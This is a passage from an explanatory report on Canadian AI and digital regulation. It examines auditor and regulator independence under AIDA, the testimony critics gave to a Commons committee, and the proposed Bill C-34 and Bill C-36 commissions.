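The bill is not yet law. It went to the House of Commons heritage committee after debate in October (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Even if the bill passed, inspections would not begin quickly. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, quoted by Geist, cited government estimates that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating.

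Section 25 of the bill would require companies to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying. Section 80 would let an inspector require anyone to provide a document or information they have that the inspector considers necessary to verify compliance or prevent a breach. The inspector would not need to suspect wrongdoing. Both versions of AIDA lacked this routine access to detailed records. A company that refused an inspector's demand could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission could also summon witnesses and question them under oath.

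Inspectors would find it harder to enter a place than under the amended AIDA. Sections 78 and 79 would require the occupant's consent or a warrant, for remote access as well as physical entry. To issue a warrant, a justice of the peace would have to be satisfied that there were reasonable grounds to believe the place contained something relevant and that entry was necessary. These conditions would address much of the objection to entry without a warrant, and inspectors could still demand documents without entering.

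The inspection sections of Bill C-34 do not expressly mention testing AI systems. This matters less for chatbots, because the bill covers only publicly accessible ones, which inspectors could try like any other user. The Ontario firm's software is available only to employers, so officials would need the firm's or a customer's help, or a legal power, to test it.

In any case, Bill C-34 would not cover that software, which is neither a social media service nor a chatbot. The government could extend some of the bill's duties to other categories of online service, but only if they pose a significant risk of harm to children. Age discrimination against a job applicant in her late fifties would not meet that condition.

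## Whether the auditor and the enforcer were independent

The auditor might have been lenient with the Ontario firm because the firm was paying for the audit. Or the Minister might never have ordered an audit, because the Minister's department was also trying to help Canada's AI industry grow. Both problems were equally real, but the critics who spoke to the INDU committee concentrated on the department.

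### Who would have chosen the auditor

Section 15 required the company to hire and pay the independent auditor. AIDA did not define "independent", though the word presumably ruled out the company's own employees. Section 15 also did not expressly empower the Minister to choose the auditor or reject the company's choice.

Suppose the Ontario firm had hired a consultancy to do the audit that had helped design the firm's age-bias correction two years earlier and hoped for more such work. The consultancy would have been judging its own advice. It could still have called itself independent, since it was a separate business and owned no shares in the firm. If the Minister had disagreed, a court might have had to decide what "independent" meant.

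Cabinet could perhaps have prevented this by regulation, because it had the power to set auditors' qualifications. But "qualifications" more naturally means training and experience than freedom from conflicts of interest.

The company would also have delivered the report to the Minister itself, so it could have read the report first and pressed the auditor for softer wording. An auditor who gave in would have risked little under AIDA, because the offence of giving the Minister misleading information applied only to those carrying out a regulated activity, which an outside auditor normally would not have been doing.

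Federal law is much stricter about who may audit a Crown corporation, a government-owned company such as Canada Post. Under section 134 of the *Financial Administration Act* (1985), cabinet appoints the auditor each year and can remove the auditor at any time, both after the responsible minister consults the corporation's board. Cabinet must appoint the Auditor General as auditor or joint auditor unless the Auditor General waives the requirement. The auditor addresses the annual report to the minister.

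Section 135 disqualifies anyone who is not independent of the corporation, its affiliates, or their directors and officers. Independence is a question of fact, but some relationships rule a person out automatically. An auditor fails if the auditor or a business partner:

- is a director, officer, employee or business partner of the corporation or an affiliate, or a business partner of one of their directors, officers or employees;
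- owns or controls a material interest in the shares or debt of the corporation or an affiliate; or
- has been a receiver, liquidator or bankruptcy trustee of either one in the two years before the appointment.

An auditor who becomes disqualified must resign immediately after learning of it.

Even these rules would not automatically have excluded the consultancy, because past consulting work is not on the list. Someone would have had to show that the consultancy was not independent in fact. But under the Crown corporation model, the audited firm would not have appointed the auditor, and this is probably the stronger protection. An auditor has less reason to please a company's managers if they cannot choose the next auditor.

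As the owner of Crown corporations, the government has reasons to choose their auditors that don't apply to a private software firm. But AIDA could have used the same definition of auditor independence without letting cabinet appoint the auditors.

### Criticism of ISED's two roles

Section 33 did not require the Minister to designate an AI and Data Commissioner, and it gave the ISED official in that post no fixed term or protection against removal.

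ISED was open about its economic role. In the letter that accompanied the 2023 amendments, the Minister argued that without AIDA, Canada would not attract investors. If ISED had given the Ontario firm a grant to expand, the Minister who announced the grant could later have had to decide whether to order an audit of the firm, and a damaging report would have embarrassed them both.

Several witnesses raised this conflict before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November 2023 (*Evidence, Number 094*, 2023). Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, a group that campaigns on internet policy, said a ministry with a mandate to sponsor AI would be tempted to "look the other way on shady practices". He wanted the Commissioner to report to Parliament instead of ISED.

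Sam Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, said the Minister would have had competing roles as champion and regulator of AI. He wanted an independent Commissioner with enough resources, ideally appointed by Parliament, who could receive complaints from individuals and conduct pre-emptive audits. He also said the Minister would have needed reasonable grounds to start any investigation, which was true of audits but not of a demand for general records under section 13.

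Tim McSorley, of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, objected that the Commissioner would operate "at the discretion of the Minister" and so would have no independence to enforce AIDA. His coalition wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and replace it with a better framework. He said the coalition had set out its concerns in a brief and in a joint letter signed by 45 organizations and experts. Yuka Sai, a lawyer at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, listed the lack of independent oversight among AIDA's faults but did not elaborate.

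A week later, Alexander Jarvie, a technology lawyer, gave a different reason for independence (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 096*, 2023). He said that AIDA left so much to regulations that Parliament would have had little oversight of the rules, and that an independent regulator would help make up for that. His argument would apply even if ISED had no interest in promoting AI, because the same people would both write the rules and judge whether companies had followed them.

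Brian Masse, a New Democrat MP, asked the witnesses about a Commissioner similar to the Auditor General. David Young, a privacy lawyer, said Parliament should appoint the Commissioner, though he had told the committee that AIDA was not his focus. Jarvie thought an officer of Parliament sounded like a good solution, as long as the Commissioner was at arm's length from the ministry.

Criticism continued after the 2023 amendments. On 7 December, nine days after the Minister sent them to the committee, Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), she compared ISED to nuclear agencies that had both promoted and regulated their industry, and said this arrangement would "inevitably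 favour commercial interests". She wanted several departments to redraft AIDA outside ISED.

The best-known example is the United States Atomic Energy Commission, though Brandusescu did not name a nuclear agency. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies. The example supports her concern, though "inevitably" goes too far. Her argument rested on ISED's incentives, because AIDA was never in force and nobody could show that ISED had shielded a company from it.

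Vass Bednar, who ran a public policy program at McMaster University, made the point more mildly. She saw a "natural tension" in placing the AI work within ISED and said Canadians would benefit from a Commissioner with a stronger, more independent mandate and voice, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

OpenMedia, two other organizations and six individuals proposed the most detailed alternative on 1 March 2024. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), they called the lack of an independent oversight body "perhaps the most glaring shortcoming" of AIDA's regulatory framework. They still wanted Parliament to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, but offered amendments in case the committee went ahead with it.

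They modelled their Commissioner on the Privacy Commissioner, an agent of Parliament. Cabinet would have appointed the Commissioner after consulting party leaders and winning the approval of both houses. The Commissioner would have served for seven years on a Federal Court judge's salary, and cabinet could have removed the Commissioner only for cause and at the request of both houses.

These critics objected to the regulator, not the hired auditors. In their opening statements, none of the witnesses who called for independence on 2 November, 9 November or 7 December discussed who would choose or pay an auditor. Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive who testified alongside Brandusescu, mentioned the Minister's audit authority only to say that the disclosure rules Shee proposed would complement it. Balsillie and colleagues rewrote section 15 to allow for public complaints, but kept the words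 "independent auditor" without defining them. Someone may have raised the question of who chooses and pays the auditor in a written brief, but it was not part of the main case for independence.

### The government's case

In its companion document, ISED defended the choice of a departmental official. Jarvie told the committee that, according to the document, the government had weighed several factors, including the objectives of the regulatory scheme.

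According to the guide to the amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the document also laid out plans for a centre of expertise on AI, structurally separate from ISED's other activities. The centre would have enforced AIDA, tracked emerging risks and supported other regulators.

There is a practical argument for bringing experts together in this way. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told the committee on 7 December that 31% of respondents to her association's survey had cited a lack of qualified AI governance professionals as a key challenge. If every regulator had tried to hire its own experts, some would probably have gone without. This supports having a single expert office, but that office could have been outside ISED.

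In the guide, the department acknowledged the complaint that enforcement might conflict with its economic priorities. The government's main answer was that the Commissioner, not the Minister, would now decide whether to audit a company.

Section 15.1 of the amended text would have let the Minister ask the Commissioner to conduct an audit. The Commissioner would have had to agree if the legal grounds for an audit existed, and otherwise to refuse and give the Minister written reasons.

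Section 15.1 would have protected a company from a Minister who wanted to punish it with a baseless audit, but it did not address the critics' opposite fear, that the Minister would discourage a justified one. It provided that the Commissioner "may" audit a company when there were grounds, so the Commissioner did not have to act unless the Minister asked. The amendments also did not forbid the Minister from privately urging restraint, and an official whose career depended on the department might have found such advice hard to ignore.

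Section 35.1 would have required the Commissioner to publish a report on the administration and enforcement of AIDA before 1 July each year. The report could have revealed a year with no audits, but the section did not require the Commissioner to list the Minister's requests or explain decisions not to investigate. Balsillie and colleagues proposed sending the annual report to Parliament and letting the Commissioner make special reports on urgent matters at any time.

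The Commissioner would have remained in ISED. The department wrote that it intended the Commissioner to carry out "key statutory functions independently", but the Minister would have kept the power to order remedies. The Minister could therefore have declined to order a correction even if the Commissioner's staff had proved that the Ontario firm broke the rules.

Subsection 33(4) would have weakened the separation further. If the Commissioner was absent or incapacitated, or if the Minister had not designated one, the Minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers. This would have kept enforcement going during a vacancy, but because there was no time limit, a Minister could have left the post empty and kept control of every audit.

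| | AIDA (2022) | 2023 amendments | Balsillie and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have chosen the Commissioner | Minister | Minister | Cabinet, with the approval of both houses |
| Fixed term | None | None | Seven years |
| Who would have ordered an audit | Minister | Commissioner | Commissioner |
| Who would have ordered a company to fix problems after an audit | Minister | Minister | Minister |
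| Annual report | Not required | Published online | Sent to Parliament |
| Who would have hired the independent auditor | The company | The company | The company |

The fourth row is surprising because Balsillie and colleagues wanted to put enforcement under the Commissioner. They proposed that the Commissioner and the Minister share the power to shut down dangerous systems, and that the Commissioner have the power to order companies to publish information. But they did not propose transferring the section 16 power to order corrections, which may have been an oversight.

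### Whether an independent regulator would have been enough

Even if the Commissioner had been an agent of Parliament, the Ontario firm would still have hired its own auditor, and could have chosen the consultancy that had worked on its age-bias correction. An independent Commissioner might have read the report more sceptically, but would still have depended on the auditor for the facts.

A lenient report that cleared the firm would have weakened the grounds the Commissioner needed to follow up with a direct audit, unless there was other evidence, such as the customer's paired résumés.

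A definition of independence like the one in section 135 would have dealt with the most obvious conflicts, especially if it had also excluded anyone who had recently advised the company. The auditor would still have wanted repeat business, which the Commissioner could have addressed by choosing the auditor and sending the company the bill. This would probably have been the cheapest effective remedy, because the government would not have needed a large audit staff or had to pay for each audit.

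Audits by the Commissioner offered another remedy, since the company would not have hired or paid the auditors. But the amendments let the Commissioner delegate the work only to employees of ISED, the Minister's department, so ISED's conflict of interest would have remained. An audit independent of both the company and the department would have required a Commissioner and audit staff outside ISED.

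### The dispute over Bill C-36

Under Bill C-27, the Privacy Commissioner would have kept enforcing privacy law, and AIDA's critics wanted a similar regulator for AI. The government has since proposed moving privacy enforcement away from that model.

The federal government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). The bill would move responsibility for privacy in private business from the Privacy Commissioner to the commission that Bill C-34 would create, and rename that commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee how the federal government handles personal information.

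According to Geist's *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), Cabinet would appoint the commission's five members and designate one as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. That commissioner would lead a division, including at least one other member, that would impose penalties and review decisions.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls the change "a serious downgrade in independence". He argues that an agent of Parliament can hold the government to account and reports to the legislature instead of a minister. He also objects that most of the commission's members would focus on online content, although privacy law covers banks, airlines and shops as well as technology companies.

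As far as Geist can tell, no comparable democracy gives both jobs to one body. Britain, for example, has the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and Ofcom for online safety. He also asks whether the change could affect the European Union's finding that Canadian privacy law is adequate. That finding makes it easier to send personal data from Europe to Canadian businesses. The EU requires an independent data protection authority.

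OpenMedia has revived its argument against AIDA in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), a petition to members of Parliament. The group objects that the commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investors in AI.

The government's main reason for the change is that privacy and technology regulation overlap. Officials gave the example of children's data, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*. A rule requiring a platform to design its service for a child's age may also limit what data it can collect about the child. A single regulator would be less likely to give a platform conflicting instructions.

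Officials said in BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* that the new regulator could also issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. But the government did not need a new regulator for binding orders, since Bill C-27 would have let the Privacy Commissioner make them. The overlap is a better argument for creating one, although Geist notes that in Britain and Australia, separate regulators handle it by cooperating.

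The proposed commission would still be more independent than AIDA's Commissioner, a department official whom the Minister alone would have chosen. Cabinet also appoints the Privacy Commissioner, so cabinet appointment does not in itself make a regulator weak. But unlike the proposed commission, the Privacy Commissioner needs the approval of both houses of Parliament and reports to them.

Bill C-36 was not law as of early December 2026. Members of Parliament were beginning to study it, according to *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* (Morin, 2026), a local radio report of 1 December. The Bloc Québécois supported the bill in principle but complained that the new privacy commissioner would answer only to the government.

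Officials told BetaKit that if the bill passes, the Privacy Commissioner would keep the role and the existing law would remain in place during a phased transition. In a later post, Geist (2026) warned that the bill would delay the modernized privacy rules until 2030 or later.
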